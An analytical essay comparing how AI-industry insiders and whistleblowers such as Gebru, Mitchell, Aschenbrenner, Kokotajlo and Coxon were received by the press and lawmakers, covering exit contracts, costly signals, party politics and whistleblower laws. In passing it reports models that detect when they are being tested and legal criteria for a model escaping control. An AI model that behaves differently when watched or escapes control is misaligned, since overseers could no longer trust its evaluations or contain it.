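At the September 2024 hearing, Toner appeared as a director at CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Blumenthal, who led the hearing, had a Horizon fellow in his office in 2023 who had come straight from OpenAI. His spokesperson told Politico that the senator makes his own decisions. Nothing published shows that a fellow helped choose the witnesses, and Toner's seat on OpenAI's board is enough to explain her invitation. The senators also heard from Mitchell and Harris, and they spent most of their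 questions on subjects other than human-level AI, so if funders had hoped to keep Congress focused on extinction, the hearing did little to achieve that.

AI ethics also has wealthy supporters and has had access to powerful people. The Ford Foundation was one of the funders that helped Gebru start DAIR, and one of its executive vice presidents interviewed her for a public series in *Making AI systems more just with Hilary Pennington and Dr. Timnit Gebru* (2023). In the summer of 2023, Buolamwini spoke to President Biden about facial recognition at a private meeting.

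The sums were much smaller, however. DAIR began with $3.7 million, while CSET had about 15 times as much before its launch. CSET is a general technology think tank, so its grants did not all go to safety, but it could afford to employ people whose job was to advise the government. Gebru has limited her choice of funders on principle, telling Scientific American in 2026 that incentives in research should not come from corporations or the military. Such funding is more likely to have affected insiders' standing than whether they were believed, because a Senate aide looking for a witness will often start with experts the office already knows.

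### A junior researcher with a huge audience

Coxon was 27 and almost unknown when he resigned, so his own rank cannot explain why he drew an audience. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when more senior people had made a similar case. In one of these, in July 2026, over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI. Lawmakers responded faster to Coxon than to any of these earlier warnings.

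Eminent people vouched for him. The news site Zeteo presented a series of experts who shared his fear, starting with Hinton. But its article appeared after his posts had spread, so it cannot have started the reaction. Hinton also supported the 2024 letter from the beginning, yet it reached a far smaller audience.

Coxon's colleagues probably helped him more. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had presented itself as the company most concerned with safety and had largely escaped this sort of criticism, which made agreement from its own staff more striking. Besides Hubinger and Marks, the safety researcher Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Even readers who had never heard of Benton could treat his corroboration as evidence of what Anthropic's staff believed, because he worked there.

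Lichtenberg's explanation depends mostly on timing. By the spring of 2026 most people opposed data centres, so Coxon was addressing a public that already distrusted AI companies. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for when people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can start by chance or because a few well-placed accounts share a post early, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. If such accounts started one in September, Coxon owed part of his audience to backers who were well connected on X, whatever their standing in science, and the number of views is a poor measure of how many people believed him.

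## Did the way they left and the proof they brought make the difference?

A listener with no prejudice about subject, gender or rank could still have trusted Leike more than Gebru because of how each left. Leike resigned and gave his reasons, and OpenAI did not dispute them. Google disputed almost everything about Gebru's exit, then accused Mitchell of taking confidential files. Anyone reading about the two women had to weigh an employment dispute before considering what they said about language models.

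Google could present both cases as personnel disputes partly because both women had already complained internally. According to Simonite, Mitchell told Dean that unfair performance reviews had held her back, and Gebru told him that a less experienced man had joined at a more senior level. In 2019 they and two others circulated an internal document about the treatment of women in Google's research teams. Even justified complaints can help an employer portray someone as difficult. Saunders, by contrast, told the senators he resigned because he "lost faith" that AI companies would make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves. His reason for leaving was also his warning, so reporters could hardly cover his resignation without mentioning it.

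Google's claim that Gebru resigned could have helped her, because a researcher who resigns over her employer's suppression of a paper looks a lot like Leike. But Google said she resigned over unmet demands, and Gebru had not meant to leave that day, so the two sides argued about whether she had quit at all.

### Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired

Leopold Aschenbrenner got a hearing after OpenAI fired him, which suggests that dismissal alone doesn't ruin an insider's credibility. He worked on the company's Superalignment team until April 2024, when it fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information.

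Aschenbrenner gave his side to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after taking out a sensitive detail. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

He blamed his firing on an earlier memo, in which he had called the company's security "egregiously insufficient". After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board and received a formal warning for it. He says OpenAI told him that it would not have fired him over the document without the warning. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* said that, on his account, the company seemed to be looking for a reason to fire him. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying his security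 concerns "did not lead to his separation", according to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*.

Aschenbrenner's case is a lot like Gebru's. Both employers objected to a document and to the employee's conduct, both employees said the company was punishing criticism, and outsiders could not settle either dispute. Former colleagues told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was abrasive and sometimes arrogant, and one of Gebru's colleagues described her behaviour as far outside the norm.

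Yet powerful people listened to Aschenbrenner. Two months after OpenAI fired him, he published *Situational Awareness*, the 165-page paper that Casey Newton preferred to the "right to warn" letter. Ivanka Trump praised it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with him at OpenAI, told Goldman he could imagine a general reading it and deciding to act. By October 2025 Aschenbrenner was talking privately with policymakers and running a hedge fund worth more than $1.5 billion. Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune's *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund later reached $45 billion, then nearly collapsed and survived with $10 billion.

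Investors who risk their own money on a forecast probably believe it, or at least believe that other investors will. But these investors were betting that AI would advance quickly, which is only half of what safety researchers say. Some of those researchers thought Aschenbrenner had turned their warnings into a sales pitch.

Aschenbrenner's paper relied on public trends in how models improve with more data and computing power, so readers did not have to trust his account of his firing to assess it. That can't be the whole explanation, because readers could also assess Gebru's paper without trusting her account of her dismissal. The order of events was probably more important. Most people first heard of Aschenbrenner through his argument, while most people outside the field first heard of Gebru through her dismissal.

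Resigning did not guarantee attention either. El Mhamdi resigned from Google over what he called censorship of a paper about large models, and few people noticed. Being fired is also not good evidence against a critic, since employers in every industry often retaliate against whistleblowers.

How an insider objects may affect the response more, since Kundro and Rothbard found that explaining the harm to the group reduced hostility. Leike wrote mainly about the consequences of OpenAI's priorities. Gebru's paper was also about consequences, but her email to colleagues, which got more coverage, was largely a moral accusation.

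### What a sacrifice can prove

Insiders who give something up to speak are easier to believe, because people who doubted their own warnings would be less willing to pay. Economists call this a costly signal. Suppose a listener thinks a departing employee is equally likely to be sincere or to be seeking attention. Suppose also that 20% of sincere employees would give up a fortune to speak freely, but only 2% of attention seekers would. When the listener learns that someone has done so, the odds that the person is sincere become

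1 × (0.20 / 0.02) = 10 to 1,

or about 91%. These percentages are invented, but the ratio between them determines how much the listener learns. A loss that sincere and insincere people are equally likely to accept leaves the odds unchanged. Even a perfect signal would establish only that the speaker believes the warning, since sincere people can be wrong about AI.

OpenAI's exit terms forced a similar choice on many of its employees. Much of their pay was equity (part-ownership of the company), which vested, or became theirs, in stages. Piper (2024) revealed on 17 May 2024, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, that people who left had to promise never to criticise OpenAI. If they refused or broke the promise, they could lose even their vested equity. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Piper thought this explained why former employees had said so little.

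Five days later Vox published some of the paperwork. The terms gave people 60 days to sign, but OpenAI gave at least two of them only seven and resisted their requests for more time to consult lawyers. After one man refused to sign and sought legal advice, the company told him he couldn't take part in future share sales. Because OpenAI was private, employees usually had to wait for the company to arrange such a sale, so he might have kept his shares but been unable to sell them. Google's shares trade on the stock market, so it didn't have this leverage over employees who already owned them.

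Altman apologised on 18 May, saying he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then found his signature on documents from April 2023 that gave the company wide powers to take it back. On 22 May executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day the company told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI also dropped the promise not to criticise the company from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. The exceptions were people whose agreements also bound OpenAI not to criticise them.

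OpenAI changed its policy within six days of Piper's first article, faster than any other company in this comparison. Piper had contracts with executives' names on them, and OpenAI's remaining staff had their own money at stake. The contracts helped OpenAI's critics, though not as evidence that AI was dangerous. A reader who had compared Altman's apology with his signature had reason to doubt the company in its next dispute with a former employee.

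### Who gave up what

Kokotajlo refused to sign before any of this became public. He stood to lose equity that Time put at about $2 million. OpenAI eventually let him keep it, but that does not weaken the signal, because when he refused, he expected to lose it.

Aschenbrenner also refused to sign, turning down equity that he told Patel was worth close to a million dollars. He then put almost all his wealth into his fund, according to its spokesperson, which suggests that he believed his forecast. But the investment also gave him a reason to want other investors to believe it, so his later statements are less convincing than his refusal.

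Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested and no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. He kept equity in OpenAI, and alarming talk about powerful AI could make that company look more valuable too. But he had also raised the idea of a temporary ban on improving models, which would probably have hurt OpenAI's business, so his shares make that suggestion a little more credible.

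Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs in a field where, Simonite noted, jobs outside the big companies were scarcer and paid much less. Neither woman chose when to leave, so their losses look less like a sacrifice than Kokotajlo's does. But both had knowingly taken risks. Gebru wrote that she would leave unless Google met her conditions, and Mitchell publicly criticised the company while still working there. These choices are also evidence of sincerity, but they may have impressed people less because nobody could put a dollar figure on them, and a figure like $2 million is easy to report.

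People may also suspect a fired employee of wanting revenge. That would be a reason for caution about what Gebru said of Google after December 2020, but not for doubting the parrots paper, because she and her coauthors had submitted it before the dispute with Google's managers began.

### Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen's case shows what an insider could achieve with internal documents. She worked at Facebook for nearly two years, studying how its algorithm amplified misinformation. Before resigning in May 2021, she obtained tens of thousands of pages of internal research, according to Popular Science's *The Facebook whistleblower’s Congressional hearing was a ‘big tobacco moment’ for tech*. Fortune (2021) reported that she gave documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, under whistleblower protections. She also shared them with lawmakers and The Wall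 Street Journal.

One document from July 2019, "Carol's Journey to QAnon", described a Facebook researcher's test account. The researcher followed the company's suggestions, and within days Facebook showed the account only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content. CBS News was one of 17 American news organisations that reviewed redacted versions of the documents Congress had received.

Haugen revealed her identity on television and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later, on 5 October. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Republicans and Democrats both praised her. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said her documents amounted to "a blueprint for reform". Facebook replied that her testimony "just doesn't reflect the company we know".

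Senators believed Haugen even though she was a woman with a middling job title, warning about present harms a year before ChatGPT. This counts against any theory that gender, rank or subject was decisive. However, Haugen had advantages over Gebru. She is white, and many of her listeners already used Facebook and distrusted it. She had also gathered her documents and arranged legal protection before going public, whereas Gebru learned during a road trip that she no longer had a job.

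Google fired Mitchell over copied files, and Haugen copied far more from Facebook. But Haugen's files reached regulators and reporters, who could see what Facebook's own researchers had found. Mitchell's files are not known to have become public, so Google could use them against her while readers could not judge whether they supported her complaints.

### Who had the better evidence?

The safety insiders had nothing like Haugen's archive. Platformer complained that signatories of letters like "right to warn" failed to connect their general worries to companies' products and decisions. But OpenAI had given most former employees freedom to criticise it, not to publish its secrets. Kokotajlo could therefore call the company reckless, but he was not free to release internal papers that might prove it.

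| Insider | Main evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Haugen | Facebook's internal research | Regulators, Congress and the press |
| Gebru and Mitchell | A paper reviewing published studies | Anyone willing to read the studies |
| Aschenbrenner | Public trends in AI progress; his account of a security memo | Anyone, for the trends; OpenAI, for the memo |
| Kokotajlo | A Microsoft test that bypassed a safety board | Microsoft, which later confirmed it, and OpenAI |
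| Saunders | Gaps in OpenAI's security | Mainly OpenAI |
| Coxon | What his colleagues feared | The colleagues, some of whom confirmed it |

Some of the safety insiders' claims support each other. Saunders's testimony about security gaps at OpenAI fits Aschenbrenner's statement that he had warned the board about weak security. OpenAI could portray Aschenbrenner as a disgruntled former employee, but Saunders had resigned and had a less obvious reason for a grudge. The two men had worked on the same team, though, so they may have formed their opinions together.

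Gebru and Mitchell had better evidence about the dangers of the technology itself than most of the safety insiders, whose forecasts depended heavily on personal judgement. If people had judged both groups only by the quality of their evidence, they would have believed the ethics insiders more.

Insiders did not need proof of misconduct to draw a large audience either. Coxon drew the largest of any AI insider without accusing his latest employer, Anthropic, of a specific lapse. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners later if the race continued.

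Unlike the parrots paper, the emails about Gebru's exit contained a secret that a reporter could reveal. This helps explain the emphasis on her dismissal, but not why forecasts with weaker support later got so much attention.

### Two years before ChatGPT

Timing explains more of that difference. Gebru left Google almost two years before ChatGPT came out. Journalists already knew about language models by then. Simonite describes a Google press event in October 2019 where a reporter asked whether BERT would learn sexist language, and GPT-3 got plenty of coverage in June 2020. But few of their readers had used such a system. Newton wrote that language models had been "exclusively the province of nerds" until ChatGPT let the public try one. Haugen also spoke before ChatGPT, but about a website her listeners knew well, so familiarity with the product probably mattered more than the year.

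Mitchell's case is the best test because her standing rose while the problems she worked on and the circumstances of her dismissal stayed the same. Google fired her in February 2021, but the earliest appearance before lawmakers that she listed for the Senate was in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. Her new job at Hugging Face may have helped, but most of her gain in standing more likely came from lawmakers' sudden need for people who understood chatbots.

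Hinton and Gebru were both speaking about AI in May 2023, to a public that had just discovered ChatGPT, but Hinton got the front page, so timing cannot explain everything. Timing did make a difference within the safety group. A former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that when Aschenbrenner published, "Even if the details were wrong, the timing was perfect". Newton was less receptive that same week, writing that the safety argument had become "a bit tedious" and that the harms from language models were more funny than terrifying. In September 2026, Coxon told Axios that models detecting when people were testing them, once science fiction, was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

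## Did political fit make the difference?

Perhaps lawmakers credit insiders whose warnings support what they already want. A senator who wants a law against stealing AI models, for example, has an obvious use for an engineer who says his company's models were easy to steal. If so, the people who left OpenAI did well in Washington partly because many of their warnings suited both American parties, while Gebru's warnings about racist output suited only one. Political fit would explain insiders' standing and effect better than it explains whether they were believed, since a lawmaker can invite a witness who is useful without believing them.

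### Warnings that suited both parties

Blumenthal opened the September 2024 hearing by listing abuses that neither party would defend. According to Hendrix's transcript, they included election interference by Russia, China and Iran, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift and schoolchildren, and cloned voices used to swindle older people. He reminded his colleagues that the Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, and said the lesson of social media was "don't trust big tech". Hawley shared his suspicion of the companies' executives.

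Most of these are present harms, so they belong to AI ethics at least as much as to AI safety. In 2025 Congress acted on one of them by passing the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored it, the House passed it 409 to 2, and Trump signed it. The parties can therefore unite behind an AI ethics concern when the victims are children or women in faked pictures.

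National security has a similar appeal. In July 2026 Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill to help AI companies share information about distillation attacks, in which a rival copies a model by training another on the first model's answers. Schiff's office described the danger as coming from "foreign adversaries" (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

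The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act also fits this pattern. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025, eight months after the hearing at which Saunders described OpenAI's security gaps. Three of the original sponsors, Hawley, Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn, had questioned witnesses at that hearing. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) begins its definitions with "AI security vulnerability", meaning any lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire leading AI technology by theft or other means. A supporter quoted by the Office of Sen. Coons (2025) called openness in AI "a public interest and national security imperative".

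Grassley could support the AI bill without accepting anyone's forecast about AGI, because it extended a cause he had worked on for more than twenty years. He and the Democrat Patrick Leahy wrote the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that followed the Enron fraud (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In his statement on the AI bill, published by Capitol Releases, he called whistleblowers "one of the best ways to ensure Congress keeps pace".

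### Warnings that split them

Racial bias divided the parties much more. In 2019 Ron Wyden, Cory Booker and Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made companies check automated systems for bias and discrimination. In 2020 the same three signed the letter to Google about Gebru. She was supplying evidence for a bill they had already written, so their support for her fits the political explanation well, though it is sometimes cited as evidence against it. A week after the 2024 hearing, Senator Ed Markey introduced an AI Civil Rights Act, again with Democratic backing.

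Republicans complain about biased AI too, but usually about bias against conservatives. In October 2025 Blackburn wrote to Google that its Gemma model had invented a sexual assault allegation against her, and said this was part of a pattern. Google withdrew the model from one of its public tools within days. Her complaint was similar to the parrots paper's warnings about biased training data and fluent falsehoods, but she and the Democrats disagreed about whom the models were harming.

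The division was not total. Blumenthal told the 2024 hearing that the framework he had drafted with Hawley would make AI companies liable when their products "violate civil rights". Hawley, a conservative Republican, was evidently willing to support a rule against discrimination by AI when it was part of a larger attack on technology companies. Neither man made preventing discrimination the main argument for the framework.

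### Who would the whistleblower laws cover?

Suppose one employee of an AI company finds that its recruitment software ranks Black applicants lower, and another finds that its newest model could help someone make a biological weapon. California and Congress have drawn up protections that treat the two employees differently.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is mostly about the second employee. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature cites advances in AI that could pose "potential catastrophic risk" as its reason for acting. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people,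 or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a model that commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

Discrimination does not count, however many people it affects. The first employee would have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower rule, which protects anyone who reasonably believes their employer is breaking the law and reports it to the government or a superior. Biased recruitment software may well be illegal, and state rules that took effect two days after Newsom signed SB 53 spell out how employment discrimination law applies to automated systems. But it is usually legal for a model to produce degrading sentences about Black people, so an employee who reported this would not have the same protection. Most of the warnings in the parrots paper were of this kind.

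SB 53 protects safety insiders less than this contrast suggests. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects. LawAI points out that contractors have no protection, that the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, and that the state attorney general has no clear mandate to act on dangers that are legal. The law would probably not have helped Coxon, who trained models rather than managing their risks and took his warning to X.

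The federal bill is broader. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of any federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the employee would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. Someone who wins a retaliation case would get their job back with double back pay.

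Both imaginary employees could use this bill. Federal law forbids discrimination in hiring, and the bill sets no minimum number of victims. A medical app that missed diseases on dark skin might even count as a danger to public health. An insider who reported insulting but lawful output would still have no protection.

Gitau and colleagues identify two gaps that affect both groups. The bill does not cover breaches of state law, although states have moved faster than Congress on both AI discrimination and AI safety. It also lets employers argue that they responded appropriately to a danger, even if their response was feeble. The first gap could hurt ethics insiders more, because Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more without any intent to discriminate. Biased software often causes this kind of harm.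 If an employee reported it to a federal regulator, they could keep their job, but the regulator might not act.

| Law | Report that an AI product discriminates | Report of a catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower rule | Protected if the employee reasonably believes it is illegal | Protected only if the employee reasonably believes a law has been broken |
| SB 53 | No added protection | Protected for some employees, even if legal |
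| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Protected if the employee reasonably believes it breaches federal law | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately |

The bill has seven sponsors, three Republicans and four Democrats, but BillTrack50 lists no action since the Senate referred it to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. Political fit had won the insiders some powerful supporters, but the proposal was still not law in August, fifteen months after Grassley introduced the bill, and they had no federal protection.

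### The law that helped the other side first

California had already passed a law that suited critics like Gebru better. The Silenced No More Act of 2021 bars employers from using settlement or exit agreements to stop people talking about illegal harassment or discrimination at work. An earlier law had covered only complaints connected with sex, and the new one added race, disability and other grounds. Ifeoma Ozoma, a Black former employee of Pinterest, helped write it after breaking a confidentiality agreement to describe how the company had treated her.

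The protection is stronger than SB 53's in one important respect, because it covers workers who tell a journalist or post on social media. SB 53 and the federal bill protect only reports to officials or to people inside the company. Under California law in early 2024, someone leaving OpenAI could speak publicly about illegal racial discrimination in the office whatever the exit agreement said, but could not count on a similar right to criticise the company's approach to catastrophic risk.

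But the act covers how a company treats its workers, not how its products affect everyone else. It would have helped Gebru talk about discrimination at Google, but not with the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

### From fairness to security

President Biden's administration took up both kinds of concern. His October 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and directed agencies to tackle discrimination by algorithms. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

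Both vocabularies then came under attack. That March, Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from outside researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute. The agency instead asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff would still study cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

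On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under it, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as "an existential threat to reliable AI", and includes unconscious bias and systemic racism in its list of objectionable ideas. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race of historical figures, which Google's Gemini had done in 2024 after developers tried to make its pictures more diverse. The order is based on the premise that developers' choices can give a model a political slant, as AI ethics researchers had argued for years, but it treats many of their remedies as sources of that slant.

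The administration's AI Action Plan, released the same day, recommended deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risk. It also called for research into controlling AI systems and for testing the most advanced models for national security risks. Safety researchers could keep working with the government if they described their subject as security, but a new name probably would not have done the same for research on racial bias.

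Britain made a similar choice under a Labour government. When Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, its remit ranged from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They may have wanted to please Washington, since the change came three days after Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Labour did not share Trump's hostility to diversity, which suggests that governments can drop bias from an institute's work without being hostile to the subject.

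All this happened at least four years after Google dismissed Gebru and Mitchell, so it can help explain why ethics insiders had less standing in 2025 and 2026, but not how people received them in 2020.

### The "hoax" and the accord

Safety insiders had no secure place in Trump's politics either. On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon resigned, the president posted that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported him as saying that he himself was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) said Trump had made the argument over safety starkly personal. Few officials had attacked Gebru's warnings so directly.

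Congress was moving the other way. On the day of the "hoax" post, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing whether to require AI companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. Schiff had written the previous evening that he had been hearing about an "existential threat to humankind for years". *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) also backed independent monitors inside AI companies. Coxon's resignation may have made Schiff more urgent, but by his own account he had already heard about the danger.

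On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) added that the companies would guard against AI systems getting into places they should not, and that Trump planned a ten-person oversight board. He also backed building data centres rapidly and told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

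Five days later Trump announced a task force on the subject, led by his director of national intelligence. In December it gave developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

The accord let Trump act on some of the safety insiders' proposals without conceding that they were right or giving up his support for the industry and his contempt for "doomers". On the five measures of reception, the insiders may have had some effect on a president who said he did not believe them. Part of the accord had companies police themselves, which Gebru had warned was the purpose of talk about superintelligence.

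### Bills for the next Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced AI by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that would have models evaluated and could block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

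It was also the only one with sponsors from both parties, though *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) names a single Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Most of the lawmakers who called for action after Coxon resigned were Democrats. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee had produced her own plan for "catastrophic" AI risks. Catastrophic risk was starting to look like a Democratic cause, as racial bias had long been. Yet safety insiders were getting more attention from Congress that autumn than ever, which suggests that insiders didn't need support from both parties.

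Insiders had a direct effect on one smaller bill. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to the July 2026 statement on pacing AI, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures from employees of leading companies. The bill would task CAISI with tracking how much AI systems contribute to building their successors. But the signatories included chief executives, so lawmakers were responding to the industry's leaders as well as its dissenters.

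### One law for both in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals with both bias and catastrophe. Companies that supply AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, lending or policing must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess "systemic risks", defined to include large-scale harm to fundamental rights and public safety. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of either set of requirements. It covers contractors and allows whistleblowers to go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

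An engineer in Paris who reports a biased hiring system therefore has much the same legal standing as one who reports that a company skipped its tests for weapons risks. Americans could have written their laws this way, so SB 53's separation of the two kinds of report was a political choice.

Still, the Europeans have treated the two dangers differently. The first draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final version, in July 2025, names four risks that every developer of the most powerful models must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is among the other risks that developers should consider. In November 2025, when the duties on general-purpose models had already begun, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules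 for sensitive uses by up to 16 months, saying that technical standards were not ready. Discrimination became somewhat less of a priority in Brussels too, without an American-style dispute over diversity, so party politics cannot be the only reason.

### Democrats in power

Political fit is least able to explain what happened in 2021 and 2022. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, and several of their senators had publicly taken Gebru's side, yet she is not known to have been invited to testify. They gave a hearing to Frances Haugen instead. Haugen talked about children, foreign interference and a company that both parties distrusted, so her success fits the idea that warnings are best received when they suit everyone. But a majority party can call witnesses without the other side's agreement. Democrats agreed with Gebru enough to write letters about her, but that support apparently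 did not lead to an invitation.

A Democratic governor also vetoed SB 1047, the bill that Kokotajlo and Saunders supported, and a Republican vice president read Kokotajlo's scenario. Neither event fits a simple division by party. Politicians' preferences cannot explain what Google's managers did in 2020 or why technology reporters led with Saunders in 2024.

Hashim writes that Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, which will allow a better test. If Republican hostility to diversity has been keeping AI ethics insiders out of hearings, we should expect the new committee chairs to start inviting them and taking up bills like Markey's. If the chairs invite only people who warn of catastrophe, that explanation will look much weaker.
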